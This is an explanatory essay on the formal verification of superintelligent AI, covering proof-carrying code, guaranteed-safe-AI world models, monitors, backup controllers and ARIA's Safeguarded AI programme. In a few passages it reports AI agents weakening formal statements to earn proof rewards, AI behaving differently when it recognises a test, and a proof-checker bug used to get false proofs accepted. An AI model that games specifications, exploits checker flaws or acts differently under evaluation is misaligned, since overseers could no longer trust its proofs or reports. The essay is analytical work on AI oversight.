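# Whether a Superintelligence Can Be Formally Verified

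## What does it mean to prove something about a system?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a specification. Engineers apply it to processors, compilers, cryptographic code and operating-system kernels such as seL4, mostly where a failure would be dangerous or expensive. Some researchers regard proofs as the only reliable way to control a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Others think that such proofs are impossible in principle, or that they would not cover the physical world, where the harm would happen. Much of this disagreement is about what a proof about a machine establishes. A water tank serves as a simple example.

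### Models, specifications and assumptions

We can prove theorems about a *model* of a computer, which is a mathematical description of it, but not directly about the physical machine. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018), a paper on what security proofs are worth, defines a proof as a mechanised deductive argument about a formal model that establishes properties of that model. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the system behaves like the model in the respects that matter to the property.

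The *specification* is the exact mathematical statement of the property to be proved. "The program never writes to a memory address above 4,096" is close to a specification, but "the program is safe" is not exact enough to be one.

Every proof also starts from things it takes as given, and these come in two sorts. An *axiom* is a statement of logic or mathematics, such as the principle that every whole number has a successor. An *assumption* is an empirical premise about hardware, surroundings or people, and it can be false. Lists of "what the proof assumes" often run the two together, although the reasons for doubting them are quite different. The general form of a result is then

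A ⊢ (M ⊨ S)

which reads: from the axioms and assumptions A, one can derive that the model M satisfies the specification S. Anyone who reports that a system "has been proved safe" has left out A and M, and usually S as well.

### Proofs and tests

A test runs a system on some inputs and checks the results, while a proof covers every input that the specification ranges over. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) showed how large this difference can be, using the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years, so testers can sample only a negligible fraction. Tests can therefore reveal errors but cannot show that there are none.

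Sampling also scales badly. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. With a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the program has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. He proposed reasoning from the program's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

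One advantage of tests over proofs is that they run on the actual machine, so they can expose a broken sensor when a proof would rest on the assumption that the sensor works.

### A tank that never overflows

Suppose that a tank holds 100 litres. In each time step an inlet valve can add at most 5 litres, and people may draw water off. A controller reads a level sensor at the start of each step and opens the valve only if the reading is 95 or less. Write v(n) for the volume of water at the start of step n, and r(n) for the sensor's reading. The model consists of four statements:

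- The tank does not start overfull: v(0) ≤ 100.
- The sensor is correct: r(n) = v(n).
- If r(n) ≤ 95, the valve may open, and v(n+1) ≤ v(n) + 5.
- If r(n) > 95, the valve stays shut, and v(n+1) ≤ v(n).

The specification is that v(n) ≤ 100 for every n.

There are infinitely many possible histories of filling and drawing off, so we can't test them all. Mathematical induction covers every history by showing that the property holds at the start, and that whenever it holds at one step, it must hold at the next. A controller is a loop, and Dijkstra called induction the only pattern of reasoning he knew of that could handle loops.

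By the first statement, v(0) ≤ 100. Now suppose that v(n) ≤ 100 for some n. If the reading is 95 or less, the true volume is too, because the sensor is correct, and adding at most 5 litres gives v(n+1) ≤ 100. If the reading is more than 95, the valve stays shut, so v(n+1) ≤ v(n) ≤ 100. In both cases the property holds at the next step, so it holds at every step.

The proof is valid, but a real tank can still overflow. If the sensor reads one litre low, a tank holding 96 litres shows 95, the valve opens, and the tank ends up with 101. If a surge in the water main pushes 7 litres through in a single step, a tank at 95 reaches 102. The tank also overflows if the valve jams open when it is full. The proof also assumes that nothing else adds water, such as rain or a hose. None of these failures refutes the theorem, because in each case the tank no longer matches the model.

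An engineer who distrusts the sensor can prove a stronger result. Suppose the reading may be wrong by up to e litres, the valve opens only at readings up to T, and one step adds at most F litres. The same induction works as long as T + e + F ≤ 100. With an error of up to 2 litres and an inflow of up to 5, the controller has to stop filling at readings above 93. This leaves the tank slightly emptier, but the proof now assumes a sensor accurate to within 2 litres instead of a perfect one. It still assumes that the valve closes.

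### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for its claim about the system to hold. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) reports proofs about the software that operates a hardware device. It acknowledges that no proof about a real-world artifact is self-contained, and it treats the trusted base as the main threat to a verification result's validity.

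For the tank, the trusted base includes the sensor, the valve, the water main and whoever checked the induction. Proofs about software can run to many thousands of steps, so people use a *proof checker*, a program that tests whether each step follows from the rules. If the checker is sound and the theorem is the one people wanted, it does not matter who or what found the proof, or how. The checker also depends on the computer that runs it. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes the trusted base of OSS-Verify, a project that proves properties of open-source software. That base includes the formal description of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker along with its compiler, operating system and hardware.

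Murray and van Oorschot quote van Oorschot and Cormac Herley's earlier statement that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". That seems about right. Before the proof, someone worried about the tank had to worry about both the control logic and the plumbing, but afterwards they only have to worry about the plumbing.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Most verification today relies on a *verifier*, a program that tries to certify that a given model satisfies a given specification. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a system that lacks the specified property, and *complete* if it certifies every system that has it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on verifying neural networks, uses these definitions. Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and a program that certifies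 everything is complete.

A simple verifier for tank controllers could add the greatest possible inflow to the highest reading at which the valve can open, and certify the controller if the sum is at most 100 litres. If the sensor is correct, this rule is sound, meaning that it never certifies a controller that can overfill the tank. But suppose a controller adds up to 5 litres at readings of 95 or less, and up to 2 litres at readings between 95 and 98. It can never overfill the tank, since 95 + 5 and 98 + 2 are both 100. The verifier still rejects it, because it computes 98 + 5 = 103. The verifier is therefore sound but incomplete, since it rejects some safe controllers.

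When safety matters, people generally require soundness and accept some incompleteness. The amount of incompleteness is important when the system is an AI, because a verifier that rejects every useful AI does not protect people who build one anyway.

### What one might want to prove about a superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the cleverest people in almost every domain, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter with more than 71,000 signatures, similarly describes it as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Bostrom deliberately left open how such an intellect would be built. This is a problem for verification because a proof needs a model of the system, and a model of a hand-written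 program is very different from a model of a trained neural network.

People would like to prove three kinds of properties about such a system. Properties of its *code* concern what happens inside the computer, for instance that the program never reads another program's memory, or that it never overwrites the routine that handles a shutdown command. Properties of its *outputs* concern what leaves the computer, for instance that the system never issues a payment above a set amount without a valid human signature. Properties of its *effects on the world* concern what happens after that, for instance that nobody dies or that the electricity grid stays up.

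The software engineer Michael Jackson drew much the same boundaries for ordinary software in *The meaning of requirements* (1997). In his account, the customer's requirements lie in the environment, the software runs in the machine, and the machine and environment interact only through shared events, such as a switch turning on. To show that a requirement holds, one has to derive it from both the machine's behaviour at that interface and a description of the environment.

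Jackson's example is a lift. The controller switches the motor on, then switches it off when a sensor signals that the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car coasts a further 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough for passengers. The 8 inches is a property of the motor and brakes and appears nowhere in the controller's outputs. If wear increases it to 12 inches, the car will stop almost four inches too high, even though the software behaves exactly as before.

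For an AI, the description of the environment is a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The research programme called guaranteed safe AI depends on having one. Jackson added the condition that the description must be true of the environment as it will be once the machine is operating in it. This condition becomes harder to meet as the machine becomes more powerful. He noted that changes in human habits are notoriously difficult to predict even when the new machine is an ordinary computer system.

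It isn't always clear from a property's wording whether it concerns outputs or effects. "The system never outputs a message longer than 500 words" is a property of outputs. "The system never outputs a message that talks someone into a crime" is a property of effects, despite the similar wording, because proving it would require a model of the people who read the messages.

### Where a true proof can mislead

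A proof about a system can mislead the people who rely on it if the axioms or the proof checker are flawed, if the model doesn't match the system, or if the specification doesn't match what its writers intended.

Problems with the axioms and the checker are the rarest, but they do occur. Lean is a widely used programming language and proof checker. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, explains how to list every axiom a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but any other needs a closer look. It may mean that someone has left a hole in the proof or added their own premise, or that part of the proof relies on the result of running compiled code, which requires trusting Lean's compiler as well. The manual also recommends stricter checks for proofs whose author might be trying to deceive, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

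Even the strictest of those checks failed in July 2026. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, a bug in the core of the checker allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "False" accepted, from which every other statement follows. A bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, had got through this way. An independently written checker did not share the bug but had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Lean's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* says that the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and that the fault lay in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. For ordinary work the risk is small. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about their proof to worry instead about the hardware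 and other physical assumptions, which it describes as a much likelier source of problems. That advice assumes that the proof's author is not looking for holes in the checker.

A theorem proved about a model may not hold for the real system if the two differ. Murray and van Oorschot give an example from computer hardware. In formal models of memory, a cell commonly changes only when a program writes to it. Row-hammer attacks alter cells without writing to them, so an attacker can use them to break into a machine whose formal model is provably secure, even though the theorem about the model remains true.

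A formal model can also be wrong because its writer described a different program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked the AI model Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially wrote the textbook version of the protocol that Etcd implements, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. In the same benchmark, formal models written by several leading AI systems scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax but about 46 per cent for conformity with the real software.

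The remaining mismatch, between specification and intention, can occur even when every part works correctly. A controller that never opens the valve satisfies the tank's specification but supplies no water. Tolmach and Klaus describe a subtler case. Researchers gave an AI tool a deliberately false statement to translate into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, which is 9 times 5. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the translation turned the false statement into a provable theorem.

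*SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for cryptographic proof systems, points out that a checker will pass such a theorem although it establishes nothing, so the statement itself belongs in the trusted base. These translation errors are not always accidental. Tolmach and Klaus observe that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when the original is hard to prove. They cite one agent whose formal statements of graduate-level mathematics were accepted by Lean as well-formed 89.5 per cent of the time but had the intended meaning 60.5 per cent of the time.

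## What do its advocates propose to prove about advanced AI?

Two papers contain the main proposals. The first, from 2023, proposes that powerful AI run only as code that comes with a proof of its safety, on hardware that will not run anything else. The second, from 2024, proposes a numerical guarantee about an AI's effects, relative to a world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on similar ideas.

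### What no intelligence can do

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its proposal on the observation that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. A superintelligence could not find two even numbers with an odd sum. Similarly, if no sequence of inputs makes a program reveal a password, no attacker can extract the password through its inputs, however intelligent the attacker is.

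Companies try to make their AI systems safer by fine-tuning them to match human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate, because making harmful behaviour rarer does not stop an adversary from searching for the cases that remain. They want AI and the infrastructure around it to stay safe even if the AI is hostile.

Their main tool is *proof-carrying code*, which is code delivered with a proof of its safety that the receiver checks before running it. George Necula proposed the idea in his 1998 thesis, and its early applications concerned modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating a piece of text as a number. The procedure has four steps:

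1. The receiver publishes a specification.
2. The producer sends a program and a formal proof that the program satisfies the specification.
3. The receiver's proof checker tests whether the proof is valid, and whether it is about this program and this specification.
4. The receiver runs the program only if it passes.

A stranger could use this method to send the owner of the water tank a new controller, with the induction proof that it never overfills the tank. The owner would not need to know who wrote the controller or what they wanted. If someone altered the controller in transit, the proof would normally no longer match it, and the checker would reject the controller.

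Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. They also suggest starting with properties that are easier to state than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

They expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, which they acknowledge is controversial. In their view, the inner workings of language models are far too messy to verify easily. Neural networks are good at learning because training can improve them in small, continuous steps, but this advantage ends when training does. So a network would do the learning, and AI tools would then translate what it had learned into ordinary code. The network could write the code itself, although Tegmark and Omohundro worry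 that a system able to do this for all of its knowledge might already need to be as capable as the AI that people want to control. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the algorithms from the network's internals.

### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. With only two symbols, there are about 10^30 strings of length 100. Anyone looking for a proof has to find a valid string among the invalid ones.

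Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, because a proof checker only has to compare each step with a short list of rules. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is just 300 lines of Python. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Similarly, finding the factors of 2,021 takes some trial and error, but anyone told that they are 43 and 47 can confirm it with a single multiplication.

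The case for verifying a superintelligence rests mainly on this asymmetry. People may be unable to follow the reasoning of a system far more intelligent than they are, or to judge whether it is honest. With a sound checker they don't have to do either. However the AI finds its proofs, people only need to trust a small program that they can read. If the AI tried to deceive its users with bogus proofs, the checker would reject them all. The July 2026 bug in Lean's checker is a reminder that this depends on the checker being sound.

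The search for a proof is also easier than the figure of 10^30 suggests. If a proof of length 100 splits into two separate parts of length 50, there are only about 2 × 10^15 candidates to search. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that an OpenAI model proved 56.5 per cent of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and that a system from Meta reached 82.6 per cent in 2022. They expected that AI would soon prove properties of programs much faster than people could. Their prediction looks good in hindsight, since ARIA later cancelled a plan to fund some of the necessary AI abilities, expecting them to be developed anyway.

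But the asymmetry only concerns proofs. No 300-line program can judge the specification or the assumptions.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them, and on the fact that a computer has only finitely many states.

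This is correct for a finite machine, and showing it doesn't really require Gödel. One could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain an unsafe state or prove that there are none. However, a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a proof may exist but be too long for anyone to write down. If engineers fail to find a proof, the system may still have no flaw, but they can't rule one out.

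### Hardware that enforces the proofs

Proofs offer no protection if people can run code without them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose *provably compliant hardware*, such as a graphics processor that will not run any program without a valid proof. They say a program could no more break the hardware's restrictions than people can break the laws of physics to build a perpetual motion machine.

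Other devices would follow similar rules. For example, secure hardware would check that an action complied with a formal specification before a drone took off or a laboratory machine synthesised DNA. Further rules would govern changes to these rules, for instance by specifying a voting procedure. The rules would apply first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make those chips and their supply chains. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part.

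An attacker with physical access might try to open a chip and change it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for conditions such as temperature, pressure and radiation, and a mechanism that erases the chip's cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They acknowledge that erasing the keys would give attackers an easy way to disable the hardware. As of 2023, they had not proved that the sensors would detect every physically possible attack, and they listed such proofs as a goal for future research.

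### A guarantee relative to a world model

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote the second proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), with 15 others. The paper calls for AI to meet the kind of standard that society sets for bridges and aircraft. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent.

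Advocates of formal verification doubt that testing alone can show that an AI is safe. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. An AI might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

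Guaranteed safe AI has three components, which Dalrymple and colleagues define formally in terms of a *policy* π, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions:

- The **world model** m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns one or more probability distributions over what happens next.
- The **safety specification** ψ gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm.
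- The **verifier** V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and may return a range instead of a single number.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls within a permissible set of values. Ideally, society would decide collectively what level of risk to permit.

Suppose the world model for the tank puts the chance of a surge in the water main at no more than one in a million per time step, and the tank cannot overflow without a surge. The probability of an overflow within 1,000 steps is then at most 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.1 per cent. This proves a limit on the probability of an overflow, but the limit is only as reliable as the one-in-a-million figure.

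The framework covers a wide range of methods, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a simulator that works as a black box | Causal models that AI has learned, with tests or full audits by experts | Proven abstractions of the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
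| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Formal statements of limited properties, or formal statements with parts that AI has learned or written | Comprehensive formal statements, up to everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, ad hoc tests or standard tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would eventually cover every input | Known coverage in finite time, a sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that people can read |

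A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. It does not require the top level, because people don't need to read a proof if they can trust the checker. Engineers can also combine levels in one system, for example by verifying its sensors very rigorously while using a weaker model of how it interacts with society.

To produce the proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it act only by adding facts to a formal library. Such a system could become an expert at finding proofs without learning much about the outside world or how to influence it.

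### Uncertainty without probabilities

Nobody can give a reliable probability for everything a person might do. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow world models to be *nondeterministic*, meaning that they list a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

The water tank example already used this approach. Its model allowed people to draw any amount of water at any time, and the proof held in every case, so nobody had to estimate demand. A world model can also contain a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions. If the chance of a surge is between one in ten million and one in a million, the verifier can use the higher figure.

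A larger set of possibilities is more likely to contain the truth, but it reduces what anyone can prove. If the model of the tank also allowed people to pour in as much water as they liked, no controller could keep the tank from overflowing.

The world model might also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the chance of an error is at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent after 1,000 steps and about 37 per cent after 10,000. For the bound to be 99 per cent for a system that acts once an hour for a year, ε would have to be about one in 870,000. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, because the proof does not supply it.

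Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their answer to a possible objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. It seems to me a good reason to write those beliefs down, though doing so doesn't make them true.

Advocates also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI needs to predict only the results of its own plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the AI might do, using a model that people have reason to trust.

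### A fallback for when the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the AI while it runs, and disable it if events no longer fit the world model. Switching it off can be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state. The backup has a more limited task, such as stopping the car safely, and its own world model makes weaker assumptions.

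Developers could also deploy an AI for a limited period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. A shorter period makes verification easier, since the proof has fewer future events to cover.

A monitor helps only if it detects the mismatch before the harm occurs. If a surge adds 7 litres to a tank holding 60, a flow meter can show that the model is wrong while there is still time to shut off the main. If the tank already holds 95 litres, the same surge will have made it overflow by the time anyone sees the problem.

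Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal is weaker than Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 one. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote mainly about making harmful actions provably impossible, although they also called for research on proving limits on the probability of bad outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept such limits as guarantees. In some cases they even accept estimates that become accurate only with enough computation. They also allow the AI to remain an uninterpretable neural network, as long as its outputs pass the verifier, and they don't claim that their approach is the only way to get a quantitative guarantee.

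### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In early 2024, ARIA published its original plan for a programme directed by David Dalrymple. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper". ARIA (2025) described the gatekeeper as an AI that would use world models and proofs to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

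According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the agency funded 22 theory projects to develop languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. One of them, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, concerns *supermartingale certificates*, which are for systems that behave randomly. In a simple version, researchers look for a danger score that is never negative and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If the score starts at 1 and is at least 1,000 in every dangerous state, the probability of ever reaching such a state is at most one in 1,000. Here too, a suitable score can be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

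ARIA also offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces, according to a notice from Innovate UK Business Connect. Nine teams worked on applications, the University of Oxford reported in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The plan changed in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably arrive by default. ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, which it had hoped would demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That work was based on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly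 available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes that hypothesis as falsified.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, succeeded Dalrymple as programme director and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems later, including ones that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

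By December 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It was also accepting further proposals, for which it requires machine-checked proofs with clearly stated threat models and assumptions. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner attacks each system they verify. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

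The ARIA programme's results so far are mostly preparatory. At least seven of the theory projects had closed by September 2026, according to ARIA. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The software company Galois is developing a benchmark of how well AI can reason formally about code. ARIA's December account of the programme includes no AI system that already operates under a proven safety guarantee. Because the agency cancelled the machine-learning work, the programme also provides little evidence on whether a gatekeeper for powerful AI would work.

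### Ammann's reply to critics

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann's reply to sceptics including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, defends only one use of formal methods, not every way they might make AI safer. The approach also addresses a particular range of AI capability, in which direct contact with a system may no longer be safe because the system could model and exploit human psychology.

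Agustín Martínez Suñé, a supporter who now works at ARIA, told Dickson that the approach does not rely on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can itself include probabilities of harm.

One comment on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible reactions that is certain to include the real ones. This is a difficult question for the programme because a model that allowed every conceivable reaction would be sound, but almost any message might then lead to harm, so the verifier would approve hardly anything. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such AIs only for tasks they could verify. ARIA's current focus on software largely avoids the problem of modelling human psychology but does not solve it.

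Another objection under Ammann's reply was that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. This is less convincing, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor is meant to detect when it isn't.

### What each proposal must assume

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal assumes that:

- the proof checker is sound and runs on hardware that works correctly;
- people can write specifications that exclude the harms they care about;
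- AI can turn what neural networks have learned into useful ordinary code, and prove that code safe, before people lose control of a system without such proofs;
- the models of chips, sensors and other devices cover every physical attack that a superintelligence could carry out;
- all sufficiently powerful hardware enforces the checks;
- people keep control of the rules for changing the specifications.

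Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal assumes that:

- the world model covers every effect of the AI that matters to the specification;
- its probabilities, its sets of possible behaviours and the estimate of its own error are accurate or err on the side of caution;
- the specification matches what people consider acceptable, even when a capable AI searches for loopholes;
- the verifier's bounds are sound, or its estimates close enough, and it can approve useful systems at an affordable cost;
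- the AI affects the world only through outputs that the verifier has approved;
- the monitor detects errors in the world model early enough for a working backup to take over;
- the developers of dangerous AI systems actually use the framework.

ARIA's current programme does not try to certify a superintelligence, so it can assume less:

- AI agents can greatly speed up modelling and proof without people having to trust them blindly;
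- people can properly audit the specifications and assumptions behind the agents' work;
- the stated threat models include the attacks that the software will face;
- organisations adopt the verified components and maintain them after the programme ends.

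## Does a proof lose its value because it rests on axioms?

Every proof rests on axioms, which no experiment can test, in addition to any empirical assumptions, such as that a sensor works. Some critics conclude that proofs never give real certainty, and that a proof about a superintelligence would therefore offer little protection. They cite either Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what any set of axioms can prove, or the need to check the proof, then the checker, and so on.

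### Gödel's two theorems

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems. Suppose that a system F is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose also that an algorithm can list F's axioms, and that F includes the usual arithmetic of whole numbers. Then:

1. F's language contains a statement that F can neither prove nor refute.
2. F cannot prove its own consistency.

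Gödel's version of the first theorem required slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra condition in 1936. The statement that F can neither prove nor disprove can be one about whole numbers, so either it or its negation is true, and F cannot prove whichever is true.

Some of the truths that F can't prove are about safety. Suppose a tank controller follows the usual rule but also searches, string by string, for a proof in F that 0 = 1. If it finds one, it opens the valve and leaves it open until the tank overflows. As long as F is consistent, no such proof exists and the tank never overflows. But F can't prove that the tank is safe, because that would amount to proving F's own consistency. A stronger system that takes F's consistency as an extra axiom can prove the tank is safe, but it can't prove some other truths.

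Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a verifier working in such a system must either miss some safe AIs or be inconsistent. This is correct, but engineers already use sound verifiers that miss some safe systems. The first theorem also doesn't show that such a verifier would miss any AI worth building. An engineer would reject the strange controller above and ask for one without the search.

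The second theorem sounds more damaging, since it means that F can't vouch for itself. But F's word would be worth very little anyway. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, so someone who doubted F would learn nothing from seeing F prove its own consistency. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of one system in another. Gerhard Gentzen did this for ordinary arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that arithmetic itself can't prove. The trust then moves to the other system. (A relative of the second theorem, Löb's theorem, matters more for an AI that has to trust proofs by its successors.)

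### How strong the axioms have to be

Widely accepted axioms have failed before. Bertrand Russell found in 1901 that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians responded by developing set theory with more careful axioms and *type theory*, in which the definition of Russell's set is not a valid expression.

Lean uses type theory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated standard set theory into the family of type theories that includes Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory extended with axioms for *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sets too large for the standard axioms to construct. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory. Mathematicians have worked with such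 axioms for many decades without finding a contradiction.

Lean's three standard axioms are also familiar. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing an element from any nonempty collection, and the third allows treating equivalent objects as the same.

Most safety properties need much less than this. In the tank proof, the step from v(n) to v(n+1) uses only addition and comparison of real numbers. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that settles every statement of this kind, even those that also use multiplication. Gödel's theorems don't apply to Tarski's theory because it is too weak to define the whole numbers. The tank proof needs one induction in addition to that theory. If someone found a contradiction in set theory, the proof would still hold in a weaker system. Some programs always halt although ordinary arithmetic can't prove it, but logicians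 constructed most of them as examples of this.

Axioms that a proof's author has added deserve more suspicion. They may stand in for an earlier result that was too hard to formalise or is false. Rute (2025), in advice about AI-written proofs on Lean's discussion forum, estimated that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. By that rule of thumb, ten added axioms would make it about 1,000 times as hard.

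### Who verifies the verifier?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the verifier is as much of a problem as the axioms. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he proposed studying verifiers as mathematical objects and classified them into types, including individual mathematicians, the mathematical community, proof checkers and superintelligent AIs. Any of them might make a mistake, so a second verifier has to check the first, a third has to check the second, and so on forever. A verifier that checks itself doesn't end the regress, because the error that makes it unreliable could also make it certify itself as correct. In practice the chain tends to stop at a person, whose brain nobody can verify.

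Yampolskiy infers that more checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct, but never to 100 per cent. He also concludes that AI is unverifiable, because an AI can serve as a verifier, and that a superintelligence is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

Yampolskiy is right about certainty, but the same regress applies to the calculations behind a bridge and to his own paper. He accepts this, writing that his argument is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". If that is enough for his argument, it is hard to see why similar confidence would not be enough for a proof checker.

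The regress is a serious obstacle only if every verifier is as doubtful as the thing it verifies. A proof checker is much simpler than a superintelligence, so most of the doubt disappears at the first step. Suppose two checkers each have a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a certain bad proof. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. Yampolskiy concedes something similar in his conclusion, where he expects probabilistic verification to give people as much assurance as they are willing to pay for.

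This calculation is weak because it assumes that the checkers fail independently. Programmers who port one checker to another language may copy its bugs, and someone trying to get a false proof past both checkers can exploit a different bug in each, as happened with the bogus Collatz disproof.

Gumbau Mezquita formalizes the regress in which AIs supervise each other. He argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so each new supervisor brings back the original problem. This is a fair objection to plans in which the supervisor must work out for itself whether the other AI is safe. It is a weaker objection to proof-carrying code, where the checker only has to follow the AI's proof. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the practical ways of containing an AI, but argues that each of them gives up some generality, speed or exactness.

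### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, simplify it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere, not merely because someone has written a proof down. The three expected that proofs about programs would never earn this kind of trust, because such proofs are long and dull and hardly anyone would read them.

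They were right that people would not read formal proofs. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) mentions another Lean project of more than 50 million lines.

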